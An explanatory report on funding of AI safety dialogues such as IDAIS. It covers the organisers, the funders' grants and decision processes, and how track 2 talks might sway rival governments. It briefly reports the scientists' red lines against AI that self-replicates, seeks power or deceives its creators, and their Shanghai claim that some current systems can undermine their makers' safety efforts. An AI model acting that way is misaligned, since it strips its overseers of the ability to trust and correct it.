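# Why funders pay for AI safety convenings, and what else the money could buy

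## What a convening is and who runs them

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether people misuse it or it escapes their control. Philanthropists who worry about such harm fund technical research and policy advocacy, and since 2023 they have also funded meetings. The best-known meetings bring together senior computer scientists from China and the West for a few days, and end with the scientists signing a statement about what governments and AI companies should do.

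### The terms

A *convening* is a meeting, or a series of meetings, that a funder pays for to get chosen people talking, whether or not they produce a document. For example, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, ran a workshop in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment and several Oxford and Tsinghua institutes. The workshop covered early warning and crisis coordination. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

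A *dialogue* is a small, invitation-only convening, usually off the record and often repeated with the same people. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a good example. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, three of the most senior people in computer science, have signed the statements from all five dialogues.

Diplomats sort talks into "tracks" by who takes part. *Track 1* means talks between governments, such as the discussions of AI during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #82*). *Track 1.5* mixes private experts with officials who attend in a personal capacity, so an official can try out a proposal and then drop it without his government ever having made it. *Track 2* means talks among private persons only. The usual example, which USIP (the United States Institute of Peace) also gives, is the Oslo Accords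 of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, which began as track 2 talks and ended as track 1. NCAFP's *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* cites William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense, who defined track 2 by its purpose, as a dialogue between non-officials that fills a gap in the official one.

The line between track 1.5 and track 2 is blurry in practice. People use "track 2" for gatherings of complete outsiders, of private persons close to their governments, and even of officials acting privately, according to the book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has supported several US-China dialogues, interviewed organisers and participants for its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. It found an unspoken understanding that both sides will brief their own officials afterwards, even when no official was in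 the room. IDAIS is mostly track 2, but an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed the statement from the Venice meeting.

A *consensus statement* is a public text that participants in a convening sign to show what they agree on. At the first IDAIS meeting, 19 people signed one that, among other things, called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety.

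Funders bring some vocabulary of their own:

- A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a funder expects a grant to lead to the result it wants. For example: a Chinese scientist hears good evidence of a danger at a dialogue, repeats it to a ministry in Beijing, and the ministry writes a stricter rule.
- *Policy transfer* is the passage of ideas or information from an unofficial meeting to people who make government decisions. In the example just given, it happens when the scientist talks to the ministry.
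- *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of the same money, time or political standing. If the price of the dialogue would have paid a safety researcher for a year, and nothing better was on offer, then the opportunity cost is that year of research.
- *Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If the ministry was going to write the same rule anyway, the dialogue had no counterfactual impact on the rule, however much everyone enjoyed the meeting.

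### The Safe AI Forum and its dialogues

The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, grew out of FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. FAR.AI writes in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that it developed the first dialogue in 2023 with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who then co-founded the Forum. According to FAR.AI's profiles of them, Heide had researched Chinese technology policy and McGurk had led a team of engineers at Meta.

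At first the Forum was not a legal entity. FAR.AI was its fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a new project its legal status and administration. The Forum later obtained charitable status under US tax law, and FAR.AI announced on 1 May 2025 that the handover was complete (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025). Elsewhere FAR.AI dates the separation to the second half of 2024, probably because the handover took some months. The two organisations remain close, and Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, joined the Forum's board in a personal capacity.

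The Safe AI Forum had nine staff across Britain and the United States, according to its job notice that closed in January 2026. Besides the dialogues, it runs workshops and study tours and does research. MATS's *Safe AI Forum* lists projects on offer to junior researchers, including work on how Chinese and Western institutions could recognise each other's safety tests and how countries should report and investigate serious AI incidents.

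The Forum has held five dialogues.

| Date | Place | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | Compulsory registration of powerful models; far more spending on safety |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | "Red lines" that no AI system should cross |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Emergency agreements between states; proof of safety from developers; research on verification |
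| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safety checks on developers; red lines that others can verify; AI that is safe by design |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Bengio, Yao and Russell convened the first meeting with Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University. They timed it for just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The organisers' website gives the date as 31 October 2023, which is when the statement came out. The meeting took place earlier that month, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, a partner in the event. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, confuses the venue with the summit's and puts the first dialogue at Bletchley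 Park.

In Beijing, the scientists listed things that AI systems must never do. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the list covers systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who took part, as describing "remarkable agreement" on these points. On the second day, the group met senior Chinese officials and company chiefs. The organisers say the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but give no other details of their reaction.

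The Shanghai dialogue, on deception by AI systems, took place in the days before the World AI Conference, a large state-backed event that already draws officials and executives to the city. Concordia AI observed that much of the dialogue's statement repeated earlier ones. The signatories had previously described loss of control mostly as a future danger. The one substantive change was that they now said some existing systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' safety efforts. The scientists again took the statement to senior Chinese officials and to executives.

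The focus shifted towards misuse at the London meeting, which the Forum held at the Royal Society with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. In the full declaration, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They also singled out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. Both the declaration and Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mention loss of control only near the end, where they present the trouble in cybersecurity as a warning about this and other dangers.

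### What happened in Venice

The third dialogue, held in Venice, gives a fair idea of how these meetings run. The same four professors convened it. An invitation from them presumably carries more weight with the head of a laboratory than one from a charity that was then about a year old, and that is a good part of what they contribute. The Forum's staff do the rest of the preparation, which according to their job notice includes venues, catering, translation, ground transport and managing suppliers. The Forum also had a local partner in Venice, a think tank called the Berggruen Institute. The participants met in the Casa dei Tre Oci, which belongs to the institute's founder, the billionaire Nicolas Berggruen.

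About thirty people signed the resulting statement, and the list shows that the organisers wanted leading scientists, people who build AI, and people who know how governments work. The scientists included Geoffrey Hinton, who took part remotely. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence came from organisations that build AI. Those with knowledge of government included Fu Ying, a former senior Chinese diplomat; Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who directs its institute for international AI governance; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Several of the Chinese institutions on the list receive state funding and advise the government, as the *New York Times* reported in an article reprinted in Portside's *Sunday Science*.

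The participants began with the red lines from Beijing and asked how anyone could enforce them. Sessions covered early-warning thresholds (ability levels at which a model may be close to a red line), government safety institutes, verification, and international governance. The scientists drafted their statement from these discussions and had it ready by roughly the middle of the event.

The policy people, including Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, arrived only then. The scientists presented the text to them, and the whole group discussed how to get governments to act on it. FAR.AI describes the same order of events in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The order seems sensible because it lets the scientists settle among themselves what they believe about the technology before anyone asks what a minister would accept.

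Organisers and participants of track 2 talks in general told Founders Pledge that the real progress tends to happen in side conversations, often over drinks. They said Chinese participants often read out a prepared statement in the formal session and speak more candidly outside it. Nearly everyone Founders Pledge interviewed thought it was important to meet in person for this reason.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) is dated 8 September. The organisers announced it on 16 September and publish it in English and Chinese. Its signatories proposed that countries set up AI safety authorities and connect them through an international body, that developers make a high-confidence case for the safety of their most capable models before deploying them, and that governments and philanthropists fund research into ways of checking such claims. After publication,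 it is up to the participants whether they talk to the officials they know at home.

### Other organisers

IDAIS puts unusual weight on famous scientists and a public text. Think tanks run quieter series. The Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre for security studies at Tsinghua hold a US-China dialogue on AI. Founders Pledge says the two sides have worked towards a common understanding of terms such as "autonomy". Scott Singer convenes track 2 dialogues at the Carnegie Endowment, according to his biography published with Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

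Other groups specialise in dialogue. One of them, INHR, organised a session on the biological risks of AI with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) runs conferences, which are larger, more public, and not limited to hand-picked participants.

Some organisations centre their work on the United Nations and the big intergovernmental summits. The Simon Institute, in Geneva, advises diplomats and UN staff. AI Safety Connect brings officials and safety researchers together alongside summits. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that it was mentioned as an existing forum for coordination at a panel during India's 2026 AI summit.

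The UN has its own process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is nothing like a dialogue in the sense used above. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that the organisers consulted for six months and received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Private individuals can still take a leading part in UN work of this kind, and Finlay (2026) writes as one of them in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*.

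### The funder's problem

A funder who pays for a dialogue can find out that it took place, who came, and what they signed. It is much harder to observe whether the dialogue lowered the chance of catastrophe, which is what the funder wants. In London, for instance, the signatories asked governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the makings of a dangerous pathogen by post. Suppose a government does so in 2029. The official who drafts the rule may have heard the argument from someone who was in London, but he may equally have heard it from a biosecurity charity, read it in a report, or thought of it himself. If a conversation did influence him, it will have been private.

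Participants sometimes report success. After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference when they drew up policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he is also one of the four people who convened the meetings, and he did not name a regulation. Even if he had, the funder would still have to ask whether officials would have written it differently without the statement, and probably only those officials could answer.

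## Who has paid, how much and for what stated reason

Four funders have publicly disclosed grants for AI safety dialogues. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly advises Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on their giving. Their foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grants in the same words as Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications and finds people to assess them. The Packard Foundation, funded by a Hewlett-Packard fortune, lists two grants on a page titled with the Safe AI Forum's legal name, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*.

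Founders Pledge has supported a wider range of organisers, which it describes in *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, *Reducing global risks*, and the *2025 Impact Report* of its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Year | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Safe AI Forum | $1,167,513 (two grants) | 2025 or earlier | Work on AI policy |
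| Jaan Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safe AI Forum | $580,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn, through Survival and Flourishing Fund | IDAIS | $500,000 | 2024 | General support |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | Safe AI Forum | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |
| Founders Pledge | Brookings | $100,000 | 2024 or earlier | US-China dialogue on military AI |
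| Founders Pledge | INHR | €115,000 | For talks from May 2024 | Dialogue on AI and weapons of mass destruction, held in Thailand |
| Founders Pledge | US National Academy of Sciences | $429,000 | 2024 | A forum to coordinate unofficial dialogues |
| Founders Pledge and other donors | Carnegie Endowment | $300,000 | Planned from December 2024 | Track 2 dialogues, and work with AI companies and officials |
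| Founders Pledge | INHR | $200,000 | 2025 | US-China dialogues on AI and biosecurity, and on advanced AI |
| Founders Pledge | Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | $250,000 | 2025 | Track 2 dialogue with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Founders Pledge | Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | 2025 | Planning of possible US-China dialogues |
| Founders Pledge | Hoover Institution, with Brookings | $50,000 | 2025 | Briefings for US officials on existing dialogues |

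The Safe AI Forum and its dialogues account for a little under $2.7 million of this. About 43 per cent of that sum came from Moskovitz and Tuna, 40 per cent from Tallinn and 17 per cent from Packard. Tallinn's share is easy to undercount because he made two grants under different names. One, in the Forum's name, went to FAR.AI as its fiscal sponsor, and the other, in the name of IDAIS, went to the Forum's own new charity.

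Founders Pledge's grants total roughly $1.6 million, with euros converted to dollars. Unnamed donors supplied part of the money for Carnegie, and Carnegie planned to spend some of it on things other than dialogues.

The table excludes general support for organisations that do much more than hold meetings, and some of those sums are large. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,461,194 over two years for the Simon Institute, more than it recommended for the Safe AI Forum. Tallinn has supported the Simon Institute every year from 2024 to 2026. He also gave $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology in 2024, a year before Founders Pledge paid the institute to plan a dialogue.

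Packard's 2026 grant is the latest to the Forum. Neither the Forum nor IDAIS appears among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) recommendations for 2025 or 2026. SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but the total came to $63.64 million, with Moskovitz joining Tallinn as a funder. A shortage of money therefore cannot be the reason. SFF names only successful applicants, so the Forum may not have applied, or the assessors may have preferred others.

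### What the funders give as reasons

Open Philanthropy says only that its $1,167,513 is for the Forum's "work on AI policy" and that this falls within its focus area of risks from advanced AI. It does not mention that the Forum holds dialogues or that they have any connection to China.

Open Philanthropy used to explain its grants in more detail. It once recommended up to $50,000 for a workshop at the World Economic Forum, and the Longterm Wiki's *World Economic Forum — Global AI Council Workshop* preserves its explanation. Open Philanthropy named the staff member who investigated the grant, described what it hoped the workshop would produce, and disclosed that he and the World Economic Forum had both reviewed the text. The Safe AI Forum received 23 times as much money with much less explanation.

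The Packard Foundation's stated purpose in 2025 was "for the International Dialogues on AI Safety". In 2026 it added that the dialogues bring leading scientists together to work on reducing risks from AI, which describes the activity without arguing for it. Packard also halved the grant and moved it from "Special Initiatives" to a funding area that covers democracy, rights and governance, and has not explained either change. The move to a regular programme might mean that Packard intends to keep funding the dialogues, although the smaller grant might mean the opposite.

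Tallinn's two grants are both labelled "general support". SFF publishes detailed calculations about one of them but gives no argument for either. Packard and Tallinn evidently regard meetings as one of several things to fund. Both have also paid for technical research through the AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

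Founders Pledge is the only one of the four to argue its case at length. In *How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, it lists seven ways unofficial dialogues might help and three ways they might do harm, and responds to the concerns about harm. It ends with questions it cannot yet answer, such as how many dialogues are enough.

Unlike Open Philanthropy's one sentence, these open questions let an outsider compare what Founders Pledge said with what it did next. In 2024 it worried that too few dialogues included Americans from the political right. In 2025 it paid for the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning think tank, to work with Brookings on briefings for the administration. It also paid the Institute for Security and Technology to plan talks that would appeal to the same administration. Founders Pledge had also asked how the many separate dialogues could coordinate,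 and the forum at the National Academy of Sciences is an attempt to answer that.

Open Philanthropy may have said little partly out of discretion. A Chinese scientist could get into trouble if an American foundation announced that it was paying for his influence on a ministry. But Founders Pledge has said publicly that participants can pass ideas back to their governments, and it still found INHR's US-China dialogues worth another grant in 2025. A funder can apparently explain more than Open Philanthropy did without making the meetings impossible.

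### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides

Tallinn's $580,000 came out of what SFF calls the S-Process, short for "simulation process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the round in which the Forum applied. It ran roughly like this:

1. An organisation applies. It may also ask for a speculation grant, which is an advance from one of SFF's volunteers. SFF had about twenty such volunteers, with some $10 million between them, when it posted *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*. An applicant who gets an advance is sure of being eligible for assessment in the round. The Safe AI Forum got $40,000 this way.
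2. Twelve outsiders, the "recommenders", read the applications. In 2024, six of them sat on a Main Track and three each on tracks for "fairness" and "freedom". Half of the twelve let SFF publish their names.
3. For each applicant, every recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do, and how quickly that figure falls as the applicant receives more. Economists call this a marginal utility function. The recommenders discuss their estimates and revise them.
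4. Tallinn makes similar estimates about the recommenders, to settle how much money each of them should direct.
5. Software combines all these estimates into a sum for each applicant, and Tallinn can make final adjustments.

How the software combines the estimates matters a good deal for dialogues. In the 2021 round, it let the recommenders take turns, each giving $1,000 at a time to whichever applicant ranked highest on their own list.

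Suppose one recommender values the first dollar for a dialogue at 10 points and thinks the value of each additional dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $500,000. She values the first dollar for a testing laboratory at 8. Her first $100,000 goes to the dialogue, because each of those dollars is worth more than 8 points there, and after that she divides her money between the two. A second recommender, who thinks dialogues are a waste of time, gives the dialogue nothing. It still receives the first recommender's money, because the process does not require recommenders to agree.

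The Forum's result in 2024 fits this pattern. The Main Track recommended $545,000 and the other two tracks recommended nothing. The remaining $36,000 or so came from a "synthetic mean recommender", an imaginary assessor whose estimates are the average of everybody's. The zeros may be weak evidence about the Forum, since the two smaller tracks had special themes and recommended nothing for many applicants. Even so, the Forum received the sixth-largest recommendation in the $19.86 million round.

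None of this requires an applicant to show results. A recommender may put a very high value on a dialogue's first dollar because they believe it has a one in ten thousand chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe. This suits convenings, whose benefits are mostly of that kind, but the estimate's reliability depends on the judgement of recommenders who are short of time.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has served in three rounds, including those of 2024 and 2025. He worked well beyond the required hours but wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

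Rules of thumb probably favour dialogues with a high public profile. An assessor can learn in ten minutes that IDAIS attracts winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and that newspapers cover its statements. A think tank whose participants talk privately and publish little has less to show, although its meetings might influence officials more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made a change to its process in 2025 that may add to this. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), applicants could now take some of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. The software gave a boost to those who accepted. Quiet dialogues are likely to benefit less, because an organiser who has promised participants confidentiality has a harder time persuading strangers to donate.

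The $500,000 for IDAIS went through a shorter process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes in *Initiative Committee*. A small group approaches organisations itself and takes no applications. Tallinn discusses ideas with two SFF advisers, Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and between two and five anonymous voters approve or reject each grant. Anyone may email a suggestion, but SFF does not promise to read it.

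A committee like this can back a dialogue based on what its members know, including things a participant told them over dinner, without needing a public result. But it publishes no estimates or votes, so outsiders learn even less than they do from the S-Process. An organiser the members have never met has little chance of getting their attention.

The committee also brings Tallinn back into decisions he had wanted to leave to others, and he took part in the discussion about the $500,000. Mowshowitz explains that Tallinn created SFF largely so that he could truthfully tell people his donations were out of his hands, because he did not want every conversation to turn into a request for money.

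### How Founders Pledge decides

Founders Pledge chooses a problem before it looks for an organiser. Its researchers first wrote long reports on the dangers of advanced AI and on competition between great powers. They concluded from these that unofficial diplomacy was promising to fund, and worked out a theory of change for it. They then looked for dialogues to support, and recommended FAR.AI to donors because of IDAIS.

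Founders Pledge sometimes helps design projects to fill gaps it finds. Current and former policymakers told its staff that they could not keep track of all the unofficial dialogues with Russia and China. *Reducing global risks* describes how Founders Pledge then designed the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks with the National Academy of Sciences. The Conclave was to meet twice a year so that organisers and officials could share information. Carnegie's grant came about in a similar way. Founders Pledge spent time developing the project with Carnegie and collected the money from several donors.

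A funder cannot observe whether a dialogue prevented a war, but with this procedure it can check earlier steps, such as whether the right people attend and whether they can reach a minister. Founders Pledge can also fund a weak step. The clearest case is the $50,000 for Hoover and Brookings, since the dialogues already existed and the grant paid for roundtables and briefings to bring their findings to more officials. It is the only grant in the table that goes mainly towards policy transfer. The $140,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology paid for a plan, which commits Founders Pledge to much less than a full series would.

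If the theory of change is wrong, every grant that rests on it is probably worse than it looks. A funder who helped to design a project is also badly placed to judge it afterwards. Founders Pledge publishes much of its reasoning in documents that ask readers to donate. Its *2025 Impact Report* calls INHR's dialogues "one of the most cost-effective approaches" of their kind but gives no calculation.

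The Fund received $8.25 million in 2025, granted $1.68 million, and still had about $7.5 million in early December. Founders Pledge says much of the money arrived late in the year. About 38 per cent of what the Fund granted in 2025 went to the four AI dialogue projects in the table. It also paid for nuclear dialogues, including talks among Americans, Russians and Chinese, which received $250,000.

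### How Coefficient Giving decides

Coefficient Giving relies on its own staff, and much of their work is private. The public part begins with its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026 and invited expressions of interest from individuals and organisations anywhere in the world. Its subjects included international coordination, so an organiser of dialogues could apply.

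Judging by the old World Economic Forum grant, a staff member called the grant investigator next looks into the proposal, and the organisation then recommends that a funder such as Good Ventures make the grant. Open Philanthropy did not disclose who investigated the Safe AI Forum or how it learned of the group. The Safe AI Forum's grants predate the change of name, so they did not come from the call that closed in 2026.

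General support for established organisations depends on a "proven track record in reducing catastrophic risks", according to the grants directory Granted AI's summary of the terms. No convening could meet this standard if it were applied literally, so the funder's staff presumably accept indirect evidence, such as who attends, whether they come back, and what people in government think of the organiser.

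An investigator has one advantage over an SFF recommender with a pile of applications, which is that he can phone participants and ask what they did after the meeting. They may tell him things they would never put in writing. This could make Coefficient Giving the best informed of the four funders about private results, but it could equally be relying on reputation, like everyone else. Its published sentence does not show which. A new organiser without a record or well-placed friends will find this procedure hard, although a planning grant of the kind Founders Pledge makes might get one started.

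### Hosts, and what the record leaves out

Some supporters give rooms, staff and introductions instead of money. The Berggruen Institute provided its founder's palazzo as the venue for the Venice dialogue. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that Andrew Yao heads, was the local host for the Shanghai dialogue. Neither contribution appears in any list of grants, and neither institute has said publicly what its contribution was worth. Renting a building on a Venetian canal for four days would be expensive, so leaving these contributions out makes IDAIS look cheaper than it is.

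Hosts also contribute things that would be difficult to buy. For example, an institute in Shanghai led by one of China's most eminent computer scientists can invite people who might hesitate to accept an invitation from a foreign charity. The host also benefits by bringing famous scientists to its own city.

Grants can fund gifts in kind. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London dialogue, had received $311,000 in general support from Tallinn through SFF's 2025 round, so some of his money may have reached IDAIS indirectly in a period when SFF's lists show no grant to it. The same may be true of the first dialogue, held at Ditchley Park in 2023, a year for which the table lists no grants. FAR.AI, which developed that meeting, received $464,000 in general support from Tallinn in the second half of 2023. The record doesn't link this money to the meeting, but some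 of it may have helped pay for it.

Phrases like "general support" and "AI policy" also make it hard to tell what the other grants paid for. The Forum does more than hold dialogues, so outsiders can't tell how much of Open Philanthropy's $1,167,513 went to them. Founders Pledge recommended FAR.AI without naming a sum, so donors who followed the recommendation could have given any amount.

The largest gap in the table is Chinese funding. Every funder listed is American, British or, in Tallinn's case, Estonian, and all of them publish their grants. Chinese participants draw salaries from universities and institutes, several of which receive state money, and it is unclear who pays for their preparation and perhaps their flights. If Chinese public bodies cover a substantial part of the cost, Western philanthropists are paying for a smaller share of these dialogues than the grant lists suggest,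 and the Chinese government has a larger stake in them.

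## How talks are meant to influence rival governments

Funders and organisers often say that dialogues build trust or find common ground, but they rarely explain how either would change what a government does. Founders Pledge wrote *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* to provide that explanation, drawing on interviews and histories of earlier talks. The paper describes ways dialogues could work and states that it is not making a definitive case that they do.

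Leaving aside the building of expert communities, which has more to do with agreement among scientists, the routes are these:

| Route | What enters the meeting | Who carries it out | Who must act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and trust | Evidence of what each side is building and why | Participants who brief officials, and sometimes spies | Intelligence analysts and the leaders they advise |
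| Solving technical problems | A question that diplomats lack the time or knowledge to answer | Experts with a draft answer | Negotiators who already want an agreement |
| Preparing official talks | Ideas that no government wants to own yet | Former officials and future negotiators | Governments deciding whether and how to meet |
| Surviving changes of government | Unfinished work from official talks | Participants who stay on, and appointees who have lost their jobs | A later administration |
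| Raising an issue | A warning about a danger some years off | Eminent scientists and former officials | Ministers and party leaders |
| Crisis channels | An urgent fear or question | Participants who know one another | Somebody with the authority to reply |

Whichever route a funder has in mind, a participant has to reach an official after the meeting and give them a reason to act, and either step can fail.

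### The security dilemma

Founders Pledge starts with information because of what international relations scholars call the *security dilemma*. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its rival can't tell that the arms are for defence, so it arms too, and both end up less safe even though neither meant to attack.

*How philanthropists can help slow the race to dangerous AI*, also by Founders Pledge, gives a version for AI. In it, two countries would both be happy to test their systems slowly and carefully, but neither can see into the other's laboratories, and each begins to suspect the other of rushing. Each then skips some tests to avoid falling behind, which makes both suspicions correct.

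Governments can easily misjudge each other's AI work. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the software inside it can do. A rival could also mistake a government's safety programme for an attempt to get ahead, because some safety research makes models more capable. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers is a common way to make it behave better, but it also makes the model more useful.

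Governments have misread each other this way before. In the 1950s, American experts were convinced that the Soviet Union had a stockpile of intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. Founders Pledge puts the real numbers at four Soviet missiles and about forty American ones. Later, the Soviet Union kept expanding a secret biological weapons programme after President Nixon renounced such weapons. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme before he defected, wrote that the Soviets took American defensive research at Fort Detrick as a sign of a hidden offensive programme.

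Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented this. Perhaps it would have, but the Soviets had already received a reassurance from the American president and concluded that he would have said the same thing if he were lying. Scientists at a dialogue have the same difficulty being believed.

### What a reassurance is worth

Founders Pledge describes trust in terms of Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Founders Pledge gives no numbers, but an invented example can show how the rule works.

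Suppose American analysts think China is equally likely to be racing towards a dangerous system or holding back. At a dialogue, a Chinese scientist tells them that his laboratory stops training any model that fails a safety test. The analysts reckon they would hear something like this 80 per cent of the time if China were holding back, and 40 per cent of the time if it were racing. After hearing it, they should therefore think China is twice as likely to be holding back as racing.

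Now take 100 such situations. In 50 of them China is holding back, and the analysts hear the reassurance in 40. In the other 50 China is racing, and they hear it in 20. So they hear it 60 times in all, and China is racing in 20 of those:

20 ÷ (20 + 40) = 33 per cent

If analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that China is racing, a scientist's reassurance that it isn't should lower their estimate to 33 per cent, provided they would expect to hear that reassurance 80 per cent of the time if China were not racing and 40 per cent of the time if it were. If they would expect to hear it 80 per cent of the time in both cases, their estimate should stay at 50 per cent, however sincere the scientist sounds.

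In the original example, the analysts fail to hear the reassurance in 10 of the cases where China is holding back and in 30 where it is racing, so hearing nothing should raise their belief that China is racing to 75 per cent. A funder therefore can't count on a dialogue to calm anybody. Averaged over all 100 cases, the analysts' belief is the same after the dialogue as before it. It falls on average only when China is holding back, and then only to about 42 per cent. Founders Pledge accepts this, arguing that it is also worth knowing if the other side is dishonest or hostile.

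In this calculation, trust affects both how suspicious analysts are to begin with and how much weight they give to what they hear. The reassurance that moves an undecided analyst from 50 per cent to 33 per cent would move one who starts at 90 per cent only to 82 per cent. Three equally strong reassurances from independent sources would bring the undecided analyst down to 11 per cent, but he should stay at 33 per cent if one ministry wrote all three.

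Much of what people say at dialogues fails this test. The prepared statements that Chinese participants read out in formal sessions carry almost no information, because the participants would read them out whatever their government intended. At a US-China nuclear dialogue that Founders Pledge helped fund, Chinese delegates said their country would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. A government that planned to make such threats would probably have told its delegates to say the same thing, and Founders Pledge warns against taking the claim at face value.

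Participants learn more from evidence that is harder to fake. They can ask how anyone could check a claim, and analysts can then compare the claim with what they know about purchases of computer chips. Participants can also watch who attends, who defers to whom, and whether the others listen when an eminent scientist talks about safety.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese documents. It left out international declarations because what a government tells its own people may be more revealing than what it tells foreigners. The paper found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on topics such as how much users should be able to learn about a system. Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in finding common ground,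 and the team did not measure how consistently its members classified the texts. Still, officials and companies have to work under these documents at home.

Talks can fail to influence a rival government even when the information is good. A university scientist may not know what a military laboratory in his own country is doing. An analyst may believe him but fail to convince a minister. A leader who would cut corners at any risk above 20 per cent will cut them at 33 per cent.

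Officials may also want the information to gain an advantage over their rival. Former American officials told Chow that official safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). This is a good argument for persuading a sceptical administration to join the talks, but a government that learns about its rival's weaknesses may exploit them.

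### Helping diplomats

Diplomats are busy, and few of them know much about machine learning. A dialogue lets experts spend several days on a question that no official has had time for, such as how two countries could check each other's safety tests. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", an idea it borrows from research on lobbying. Some political scientists argue that lobbyists mostly do free work for legislators who already agree with them.

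The comparison also shows that a detailed inspection scheme can help a negotiator who wants an agreement and has no scheme, but it won't make his minister want an agreement. The experts may also be wrong. Founders Pledge worries that a dialogue could promote the loudest part of a field over the rest, and it advises funders to support people with differing views unless they are very confident in one group.

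Unofficial meetings are also used to prepare for official talks. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist who ran private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians before the Oslo Accords, thought such meetings could do this by training future negotiators, supplying ideas, and making negotiation politically possible. Officials can also have a participant raise a proposal to see how the other side would react.

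The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, achieved little. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recounts that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports.

By that time IDAIS had met twice, and Brookings and Tsinghua had a dialogue of their own. Either nobody at these meetings had noticed the mismatch, or somebody had and couldn't do anything about it. The second explanation is quite plausible, because China had good reason to ask for chips whatever its scientists thought about safety, and an unofficial dialogue can't remove a conflict of interest. Singer, who convenes such dialogues, thinks Washington should refuse any trade of chips for safety, and recommends a narrow discussion of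 how to test models for extreme risks.

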